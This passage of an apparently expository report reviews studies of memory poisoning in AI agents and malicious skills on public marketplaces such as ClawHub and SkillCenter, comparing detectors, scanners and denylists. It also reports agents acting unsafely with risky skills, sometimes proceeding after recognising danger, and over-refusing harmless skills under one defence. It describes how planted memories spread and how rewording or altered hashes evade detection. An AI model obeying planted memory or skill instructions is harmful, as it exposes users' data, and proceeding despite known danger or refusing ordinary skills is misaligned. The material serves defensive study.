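| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% | 6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false instruction but often followed one that was already in its memory. But when the researchers took attacks that had already succeeded and tried them on Claude's public website, the model saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases.

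In these tests, the agent's memory was a plain text file, MEMORY.md, as readable as anything in PANDO's library. Most models still acted on the false entry in about four out of five related tasks. The agents also rarely warned users. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4.6, models that didn't follow the instruction usually ignored it without comment, so it stayed in the file for the next task.

### How the search method changed the risk

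Pulipaka and colleagues also compared two ways of finding memories. In one, a second language model received all the memories and chose the relevant ones. In the other, an embedding search always returned the 5 or 15 closest entries.

| Type of memory and request | Chosen by a model | Five closest embeddings | 15 closest embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False instruction, related request | 94–98% | 100% | 100% |
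| False instruction, unrelated request | 13–19% | 98–99% | 99% |
| False preference or fact, related request | 90–95% | 90–92% | 97–99% |
| False preference or fact, unrelated request | 3–8% | 3–6% | 34–44% |

The figures are the percentage of cases in which the search returned the planted memory. For unrelated requests, embedding search returned nearly every false instruction, while the model left most of them out. GPT-5.5 acted on 13% of the unrelated instructions it received, so a false instruction would affect about 13% of its unrelated tasks under embedding search and about 2% when the model selects the memories.

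The comparison wasn't quite fair to embedding search. The researchers enlarged its pool to 40–60 memories, and it had to return a fixed number of them even if none was relevant. A minimum similarity score might have excluded some of the false instructions, but the researchers didn't test one. The 34–44% for preferences is also only slightly more than chance, since picking 15 of 40–60 entries at random would include any given one 25–38% of the time.

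Chance can't explain the 99% for instructions, which Pulipaka and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the tasks and the planted instructions. The other memories in the pool were facts about the user, so the planted entry may have been the only one that resembled a task. In a skill library, every entry describes a procedure, so more of them would resemble the task and the planted one might be retrieved less often.

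Embeddings can also help a reviewer find reworded attacks. Assistants usually reword a memory when they save it, so a search for the exact wording of a known attack can miss it. A reviewer who has found one bad entry could then read its nearest neighbors in the vector store. PANDO's keyword blacklist has no equivalent way to find similar entries.

### Links and copies

Memory systems often connect and rewrite their entries, which makes a poisoned entry harder to trace. Yang and colleagues tested five systems on series of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. The attacker only added text to one tool result, such as an email the agent had opened. The table gives results for the 93 series that each stayed within one area, with planted text that the researchers had refined for each memory system.

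| Memory system | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved planted text | Series in which it later did what the attacker wanted | Retrievals that included a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93% | 71% | 63% |
| Memora | 93% | 67% | 52% |
| Letta | 72% | 51% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 72% | 40% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 30% | 37% |

Without the refinement, the attacker succeeded at least once in 15–46% of the series.

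The last column covers entries that the system wrote or changed after the poisoning. For example, an agent may follow a planted instruction and then save a record of the task that repeats it. With A-MEM, 63% of the retrievals of planted text included such a copy. Each row is easy to delete, but deleting the original would leave the copies in place.

Links between records can also hide planted text from a reviewer. Memora stores short facts and links them to records of the sessions they came from. In one case, a search returned 12 facts, and the system followed their links to seven session records. One of those records, linked from a harmless fact, contained planted text that the search itself hadn't found. A reviewer who read only the 12 facts would have missed it. PANDO's routines carry a similar risk when they call functions in other files.

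Graphiti showed the opposite pattern in one unrefined banking run. It stored the planted text word for word, but its search returned only short facts that omitted it. A reviewer reading the database would have found an instruction that the agent never received. To find out what influences an agent, a reviewer has to see both what the software stored and what it put in the prompt.

A fuller memory weakened the attack. When the researchers loaded an average of 48 ordinary conversations into memory before a mixed series of tasks, Letta retrieved the planted text in 8% of later tasks instead of 56%, and its agent never acted on it. With Memora, the agent still acted on the planted text at least once in 45% of runs. Tests that begin with an empty memory probably overstate the danger to established users.

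Finding all the copies would be easier if each entry recorded its source and which older entries were in the prompt when the system wrote it. A reviewer could then trace the original to every entry that may have come from it. Yang and colleagues traced copies by comparing the memory before and after the poisoned session, then checking which later entries contained the planted text. A team could similarly compare saved versions of either a database or a folder of text files.

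### What detectors need to see

MEMSAD, Gowda's detector, checks an entry before the agent saves it. A planted memory has to resemble future requests or the agent won't retrieve it, so the detector treats an unusually close resemblance to past requests as a warning sign:

score = ½ × highest similarity to a past request + ½ × average similarity to past requests

The detector rejects an entry whose score is more than two standard deviations above the average for entries known to be good. If good entries average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the limit is 0.40. An entry with a highest similarity of 0.70 and an average of 0.20 scores 0.45, so the detector rejects it. A very useful skill would also resemble many requests, which could cause false alarms in practice, although Gowda found almost none with artificial memories.

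Gowda tested several detectors against three published attacks. In AgentPoison, the attacker can write to the store, and the agent retrieves the planted entry when a request contains a special phrase. In MINJA, the attacker can only send the agent ordinary requests, and in InjecMEM, the attacker interacts with the agent only once.

| Detector | What it needs | AgentPoison caught | MINJA caught | InjecMEM caught | False alarms |
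|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMSAD | embeddings of the entry and of past requests | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Search for suspicious text patterns | readable text | 60% | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Hidden mark on legitimate entries | control over everything the agent saves | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

MEMSAD caught every AgentPoison entry once its calibration included the attack's special phrase, but a defender may not know that phrase. Replacing a few words with synonyms got 80–100% of planted entries past MEMSAD without making the agent any less likely to retrieve them. These samples are small, with five to 15 planted entries per attack.

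The pattern search offers some direct support for readable storage. It did at least as well as MEMSAD against all three attacks, and it works only if the software can read the entry. Comparing letter sequences also requires the text, and adding this comparison to MEMSAD raised its detection of InjecMEM from 20% to 60%. However, the pattern search had a 10% false-alarm rate, so a person would have to check about 100 good entries in a library of 1,000.

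The hidden mark scored perfectly in a simulation, but Gowda warns that it fails if the agent's automatic saving bypasses the software that adds the mark. Srivastava and He propose, but didn't test, a related defense in which the agent signs each successful experience with a secret key and later ignores any record without a valid signature. This would block records that an attacker wrote directly, but it might not block a procedure that the agent learned from a misleading web page, because the agent would sign that too.

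Pulipaka and colleagues tried to stop false memories before the assistant saved them, by telling it not to save things at a document's request. With one automatically refined version of these instructions, Kimi K2.6 saved 6% of the false preferences and facts instead of 95%, but this rose to 65% when the researchers adapted the attack to the defense. Marking the document as untrusted worked better for Kimi K2.6, which then saved 3–5% under either attack, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still saved 56–79%. The researchers also had a separate model scan incoming documents, and the best scanner located the planted text accurately. Scanning requires the original document, though, which someone reviewing only the saved memory may no longer have.

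*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied a detector that reads the log of an agent's tool calls. It looks for a memory retrieval followed by an outgoing message, as would happen if a planted memory told the agent to send data to an attacker. In one test, this pattern appeared in all 80 successful attacks when the agent had to call a tool to read its memory, but in none of 141 when the surrounding software inserted the memory into the prompt, because the log then contained no retrieval.

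The pattern the detector looks for also appeared in 25–58% of harmless sessions across 13 models, since people often ask an agent to look up an address and write to it. If one session in 100 were an attack, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be real, which means roughly 25 or more false alarms for each real one. Even with an added check on the recipient, the detector flagged 45% of legitimate emails to outside addresses. Leong recommended the detector as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but later withdrew the recommendation.

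The same log can help after someone notices a suspicious message, because it can show which memory the agent read beforehand. Leong notes that existing monitoring standards can also record retrievals made by the software around the model. In PANDO, that software selects the skills, so a log of the model's tool calls might miss them, but PANDO logs every skill it uses. A reviewer could use that record to trace an unwanted action back to the skill file.

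## ClawHub and SkillCenter: finding and withdrawing bad skills in public collections

Public skill collections test the claim that readable skills are easier to audit on a much larger scale than any memory experiment. They contain hundreds of thousands of skills that anyone can open and check. Attackers have added harmful skills, and the people who run the collections have had to find and remove them.

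### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is the marketplace for its skills. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that the company Koi Security had found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. According to SC Media, those 2,857 were all the skills on the site at the time. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with help from his own OpenClaw assistant.

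Koi linked 335 of the 341 skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These 335 looked like ordinary tools, such as a video summarizer or a cryptocurrency tracker. Their instructions listed a "prerequisite" that was really Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that used the same trick. It claimed to work with Google's office software, and its "Prerequisites" section told the agent to download and run a program from an outside address. Anyone could read this harmful request, which was in plain English in the main file, but it could have seemed ordinary because real software often has prerequisites too. The malware was stored elsewhere, so a check of the skill's own code would have found little.

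### Counting the bad skills on ClawHub

Other companies published very different figures. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, confirmed 76 malicious skills for the security company Snyk. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate of about 17%. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, cite Cisco's figure of more than 800, and Guo and colleagues cite 1,184 from the Chinese company Antiy.

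| Company | Malicious skills | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 341 | 2,857 skills, so 11.9% |
| Bitdefender | about 17% | skills it analyzed from the first few weeks |
| Snyk | 76 | confirmed by hand among 3,984 skills |
| Cisco | more than 800 | "roughly 20%" of ClawHub |
| Antiy | 1,184 | uploads in a coordinated campaign |

Snyk's total is the lowest because its researchers counted only skills they had confirmed by hand, and they didn't have time to check everything their scanner flagged. The scanner found at least one critical problem in 534 skills.

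Cisco's percentage seems to be based on an outdated count of the marketplace's skills. Eight hundred is a fifth of about 4,000, roughly the number ClawHub held in early February. By 9 March it held 18,412, of which 800 would have been about 4%.

These totals are a poor guide to the number of attackers. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and found that 81% came from two accounts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that one party had used a program to create more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern.

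The two teams also disagree about how often attacks use prompt injection, meaning deceptive instructions to the agent. Snyk's researchers found it in 91% of their confirmed cases, while Guo and colleagues call it nearly absent from theirs. The teams probably classify the same trick differently, since a false prerequisite deceives the agent but does so to install ordinary malware.

### What the marketplaces' scanners flag

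ClawHub now scans skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and with its own detector based on a language model. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares ClawHub with two other marketplaces: Skills.sh, which uses several outside scanners, and SkillsDirectory, which applies more than 50 fixed rules. All three show the results to users.

The scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. A warning on almost half of ClawHub's skills does little to help someone choose one.

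Part of the difference in flag rates comes from the skills themselves. On ClawHub, 44.1% of skills include a script, compared with 12–16% elsewhere, and scripts give a scanner more to flag. The choice of scanner matters more. ClawHub and Skills.sh were 24 points apart when each marketplace used its own tool, but 3 to 12 points apart when Holzbauer and colleagues used the same tool on both. Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh, while their own analysis with GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8% and 27.3%.

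Scanners' results also differ for individual skills. Five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five.

A scanner's ranking can depend on the attacks in the test. Guo and colleagues found that VirusTotal's detection rate differed by 66 percentage points between sets of malicious skills. It ranked first when they tested only skills found in public collections, most of them from one cryptocurrency-theft campaign, and near the bottom on a broader set. VirusTotal may therefore protect ClawHub fairly well against a repeat of a known campaign, but much less well against a new kind of attack.

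### Weak, powerful and malicious skills

Researchers' estimates differ even more than the scanners' results, partly because they measure different things.

| Measurement | Result | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Study of 31,132 skills | 26.1% | a security weakness in the files |
| Study of 98,380 skills | 157 skills, or 0.16% | harmful behavior confirmed in a test run |
| Scanners on three marketplaces | 6–46.8% | an automatic warning |
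| MalSkills, 150,108 skills | 400 skills, or 0.27% | malicious in the judgment of human reviewers |

The 26.1% includes skills written carelessly but without malice, like most of those that leaked credentials. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same study found signs of malicious intent in only about one skill in twenty.

The figure of 157 is a minimum, because those researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that a search of the files had flagged for suspicious patterns. They would have missed any malicious skill whose files looked harmless.

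Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP in July and August 2026, measuring intent separately from what each skill could do. About one in twenty appeared malicious, but seven in ten had at least one powerful ability, such as reading files or running commands, and half of all skills could run commands. A scanner that warns about every powerful ability will flag most of a marketplace, including the many skills that need those abilities to work.

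Users can't rely on a skill's own description of what it needs. Only 770 of 6,061 skills had an entry in the SKILL.md field for allowed tools, and 59% of those could do more than the field listed. In at least one major agent, the field only turns off confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves all other tools available.

### What the surrounding project adds

Holzbauer and colleagues tested how often the project a skill belongs to explains a warning about it. For example, a skill that sends a login token to a server looks suspicious by itself, but users may want it to do that if it is part of a project for managing that server.

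They drew a random sample of 3,000 skills that had a GitHub project available and that both Cisco's scanner and their GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as high risk. They could download the project for 2,887 of them. A language model then compared each of these skills with its project's description and up to three of the project's files, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

This suggests that nearly all of the warnings were false alarms, but the evidence is weaker than the percentage implies. There is no list of known malicious projects to check the model against. Two researchers reviewed 18 of the flagged projects and judged them all harmless, but that could plausibly happen even if up to 15% of the flagged projects were malicious. The 15 remaining cases also include only skills that fit their project, in projects that themselves look suspicious, so they might not include a malicious skill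 that an attacker slipped into an honest project.

The sample contained no skills from ClawHub either, because ClawHub hosts its own files and doesn't link them to a GitHub project. The result therefore can't show how many of the warnings on ClawHub, where most of the known attacks took place, were false. An attacker who knows about the check could also build a convincing project around a bad skill.

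The check is cheap enough for routine use. It cost about one cent per skill, or a fifth of a cent when the model provider could reuse earlier processing. At the higher price, checking a marketplace of 100,000 skills would cost about $970.

### MalSkills: 620 warnings and 400 confirmed cases

A different approach is to follow data through all the files of a skill. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that claims to diagnose connection problems. Its instructions ask the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A settings file adds the user's cloud password file to the bundle, and a script uploads the bundle to a server. Each file looks normal by itself, so a reviewer can see the theft only by connecting them.

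The MalSkills software lists a skill's sensitive operations, such as reading a password file or contacting a server, and traces the data that passes between them. A language model then checks whether this chain of operations fits the skill's purpose. In a test on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, the software caught 92 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 harmless ones. Without the language model's check, it wrongly flagged 49 harmless skills.

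Wang and colleagues then scanned 150,108 skills from seven public collections, and the software flagged 620. Two researchers independently reviewed each flagged skill, and a third decided when they disagreed. They confirmed 400 as malicious, and about 90% of those stole data.

| Collection | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 252 | 230 |
| Skills.rest | 112 | 58 |
| Skills Directory | 97 | 25 |
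| SkillsMP | 58 | 35 |
| SkillsLLM | 51 | 25 |
| Smithery | 39 | 20 |
| Skills.sh | 11 | 7 |

ClawHub, Skills Directory and Skills.sh already scanned their skills, but 262 of the confirmed cases came from these three platforms. Wang and colleagues gathered the ClawHub skills partly from an archive, so some of the 230 ClawHub cases may no longer have been available to users. The platforms had not responded to the reports when the paper appeared.

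Many of the other 220 flagged skills did something that looked risky, such as downloading and running an installer. The reviewers would often have needed the downloaded program as well to decide whether this was harmful, so readable instructions alone may not be enough to audit a skill.

Malicious skills are rare, so even a good scanner can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose a collection has 10,000 skills and 60 are malicious, close to the share that Wang and colleagues confirmed on ClawHub. On their test set, Cisco's scanner caught 96% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 23% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would catch 58 of the 60 and flag about 2,290 harmless skills. A reviewer would have to check about 40 warnings to find one malicious skill.

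### Whether agents notice a risky skill

An agent reads a skill before using it, so it could act as a last reviewer. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenSkillRisk* with 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. They paired each skill with a harmless task and ran the agent in an isolated environment with fake passwords and services. In the prompt, they reminded the agent that users might not know about hidden risks.

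| Agent software and model | Acted unsafely | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1% | 78.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 79.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 76.4% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 19.8% |

Even the safest combination did something dangerous in about one case in six. In 8% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent recognized the danger but went ahead anyway or warned the user too late.

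Of the 263 skills, 139 were plainly malicious. The other 124 were risky only in some situations, for example when the user hadn't authorized what the skill was about to do. On average, agents acted unsafely with 22.0% of the malicious skills and 35.6% of the others. They did worst with skills that tried to take over the instructions controlling the agent, and reported these to the user in only 19% of cases.

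Liu and colleagues also wrote a skill that told agents how to recognize these risks. It helped only a little when agents could choose whether to open it. When the software always loaded it first, unsafe actions by Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 20.5% to 7.2%. But across the models tested this way, agents reacted too cautiously to 22.5% of harmless skills, compared with 1.9% when loading was optional.

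These agents worked through typed commands, so the rates may differ for browser agents. Models newer than the ones tested may do better.

### Whether people find faults in what they can read

The case for readable skills depends on people noticing problems in things they can see. Experiments on predictive models give a reason to doubt that they do. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested 3,800 people. Participants received predictions from models that worked identically, but only some participants could see inside them. The models also used either few or many inputs.

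People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following the model when it was right, and people who saw a clear model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect the extra information overloaded them. In the published version, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) advise developers to test whether a readable model helps people instead of trusting intuition.

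A reviewer who can predict which skill an agent will choose may still overlook a harmful line in it, even though an instruction to install a strange program may be easier to spot than a wrong number from a predictive model.

The result also suggests keeping skills short. PANDO's routines have a few steps each, so they resemble the clear model with few inputs. Other collections are much harder to read. Wang and colleagues looked at projects behind the 157 malicious skills from the earlier study, and those they could still download averaged more than 4,000 files. They left those skills out of their test set, partly because checking them by hand was impractical.

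The study by Pandey and colleagues includes the most careful human review of skills so far. Reviewers independently read every file of 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had considered harmless. They found no missed threats, so the true share of missed threats among such skills is probably below about 2%. A lead reviewer checked each suspicion against the files and rejected two that had seemed plausible. In one, a supposed device fingerprint was a random number that the skill had generated itself.

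That review is better evidence that the scanner works than that the reviewers can catch threats. The result would look the same if the reviewers had missed the same threats as the scanner. Neither Pandey and colleagues nor the MalSkills team tested their reviewers with planted harmful skills or an unreadable collection.

The public collections show that outsiders can find bad skills if they have time and suitable tools. Koi and Snyk did not need ClawHub's permission to read its files. The same search would have been much harder if the skills had been adapters.

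Finding the time to review skills is the harder problem. Guo and colleagues report that daily submissions to major platforms grew from under 50 to more than 500 within weeks. At five minutes per skill, reviewing 500 submissions would take about 42 hours, so a platform would need at least five full-time reviewers.

### SkillCenter's two collections

*SkillCenter*, released in July 2026, is the library of 216,938 skills in which keyword search often failed to find the right one. Its developers wrote software that generated 114,565 of the skills from scientific papers and technical sources, and they copied the other 102,373 from GitHub and ClawHub. They keep the two groups separate, and users can install only the generated skills.

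The first group has passed a quality check, but not a safety check. A language model scored each skill for clarity, accuracy and usefulness, and gave 82% of them the same score, 4 out of 5. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't look for hostile instructions, exposed passwords or harmful operations. They say a clear and practical skill that steals a user's data would be "worse than no skill at all", and advise against using the library with agents that run unsupervised outside an isolated environment.

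The copied skills, including 11,389 from ClawHub, didn't even go through the quality check. SkillCenter distributes its skills as database files that work offline, so a bad skill can stay on a user's computer after both ClawHub and SkillCenter have deleted it.

Sha and colleagues plan to add safety checks and labels for risky abilities, such as deleting files or handling passwords. An agent in an isolated environment could then limit itself to low-risk skills. They also plan to leave unsafe skills out of future releases and to publish a signed denylist for copies people have already downloaded.

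### How a signed denylist works

They haven't published a format for the list, but such lists usually work in the same way:

1. The maintainers confirm that a skill is harmful and add an entry with something to recognize it by, a reason and a date.
2. They sign the list with a secret key. The signature is a number computed from the key and the exact contents of the list.
3. The user's software downloads the list and checks the signature with a matching public key, which it received when the user installed it.
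4. If the signature is valid, the software blocks every skill that matches an entry.

If an attacker who controls the download removes an entry from a signed blocklist or adds a rival's harmless skill, the signature check fails. The attacker could still send last month's list, since its signature remains valid, so each list also needs a number and an expiry date. The signature shows who issued the list, but it doesn't prevent the maintainers from blocking a good skill by mistake.

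Sha and colleagues have in mind "managed deployments", in which an organization controls the software on its members' computers. But a person who installs SkillCenter once and never connects again keeps every bad skill that came with it.

A denylist also works only for users who want protection, so it helps much more against malicious skills than against the misuse of skills that work as advertised. Someone tricked into installing a skill that steals passwords would want it blocked, but someone who downloaded a bulk-messaging skill to send spam will ignore the list or delete it.

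### Recognizing a renamed skill

The list also has to match a skill after its author changes it. Suppose a skill called "guitar-deals" finds cheap guitars but secretly sends the user's browser cookies to a stranger's server. The maintainers can describe it on the list in four ways.

The simplest way to identify a bad skill is by its name, much as PANDO's blacklist uses keywords. The second is by file hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, but changing a single letter produces a different one. The third is by similar text, measured by how many short word sequences two files share. The last is by behavior, in this case reading browser cookies and sending them to an address the task doesn't need.

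| Version of the skill | Name | File hash | Similar text | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Uploaded as "music-bargains" with the same files | missed | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| New name inside the files as well | missed | missed | blocked | blocked |
| Text and code rewritten | missed | missed | missed | blocked if a test triggers the theft |
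| Theft moved to a program that the skill downloads later | missed | missed | probably blocked | blocked if the test receives that program |
| Someone else's honest skill called "guitar-deals" | wrongly blocked | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Honest skill that copies cookies to the user's second computer | allowed | allowed | allowed | may be wrongly blocked |

In the third row, the maintainers could do better by hashing each file separately. If the attacker changed the name only in the instructions, the hash of the cookie-stealing script would still match.

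Text similarity is easy to measure, but a few edits can be enough to avoid a match. SkillCenter compares sequences of five words and treats two skills as near-copies if they share at least 80% of the distinct sequences found in either one. A skill of 100 words has 96 such sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct sequences, or 90%. After three changes far apart, they share 81 of 111, or 73%, and no longer count as near-copies. Even an innocent update can come close to the limit. Two versions of a real skill that differed only in version number and date were about 83% similar.

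Loosening the limit on text similarity would block harmless skills. Sha and colleagues found the same presentation-editing skill in 41 GitHub projects. If someone added a harmful line to one copy, matching on similar text would also block the other 40, while a file hash would identify only the altered copy.

Embeddings aren't a reliable replacement yet. Sha and colleagues tested seven models for finding skills with the same meaning. At the same similarity threshold, the models marked between 49% and 93% of the library as near-copies, and a manual check showed that the closest pairs were usually different skills on related topics.

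Matching by behavior keeps working through the most changes to a skill, but it takes the most work. Someone has to run the skill or trace its data, then decide whether the data transfer serves the user. MalSkills automates part of this by turning recurring patterns into rules for later scans. A denylist could contain such rules, but the user's software would have to analyze each skill instead of comparing a short code.

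### What attackers reused

Evidence from ClawHub suggests that file hashes would have worked well for catching copies of known malicious skills. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious skills that ClawHub had removed, and only 100 remained after they used hashes to drop identical copies. A list of those 100 hashes would have matched all 597, while a list of names would have needed a new entry each time an attacker renamed a copy.

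But these attackers had no hash list to evade. Once a marketplace uses one, they can change a letter before each upload to get past it. A hash list would still stop old copies and careless attackers, and it almost never blocks a harmless skill.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also saw attackers republish the same skill under new names and from new accounts. When their report came out, eight of their 76 confirmed bad skills were still on ClawHub, all from four accounts. Blocking accounts would remove many bad skills at once, at least until the attackers opened new accounts.

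A hash can also show that a skill has changed since someone reviewed it. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly send users to GitHub for the files. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose links led to seven abandoned GitHub projects. Someone else could have registered the old account names and put different files at the same addresses, under names users trusted. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this. If the marketplace had stored the hash of the reviewed version, a user's software could have rejected any replacement.

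Hashes don't help when a skill fetches its instructions from the internet each time it runs. Snyk's scanner found such outside dependencies in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. One skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, regularly downloaded a new version of its instructions. The site's operator could have changed those instructions and redirected the agents of 1.5 million users without altering the reviewed file. A marketplace could require skills to include everything they need, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend.

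Removing a bad skill can also destroy evidence. When Wang and colleagues looked for the 157 malicious skills from the earlier study, they could retrieve only 57, because many of the GitHub projects were gone. They ran that study's published scanner on the 57, and it detected six. They couldn't tell whether it would have done better on the 100 missing skills.

A marketplace should therefore keep a private copy of what it removes, so that others can check the decision and test new scanners. Liu and colleagues do something similar with their 263 risky skills, which they share only with safety researchers who agree not to redistribute them or use them against real people. They publish the test software and overall statistics.
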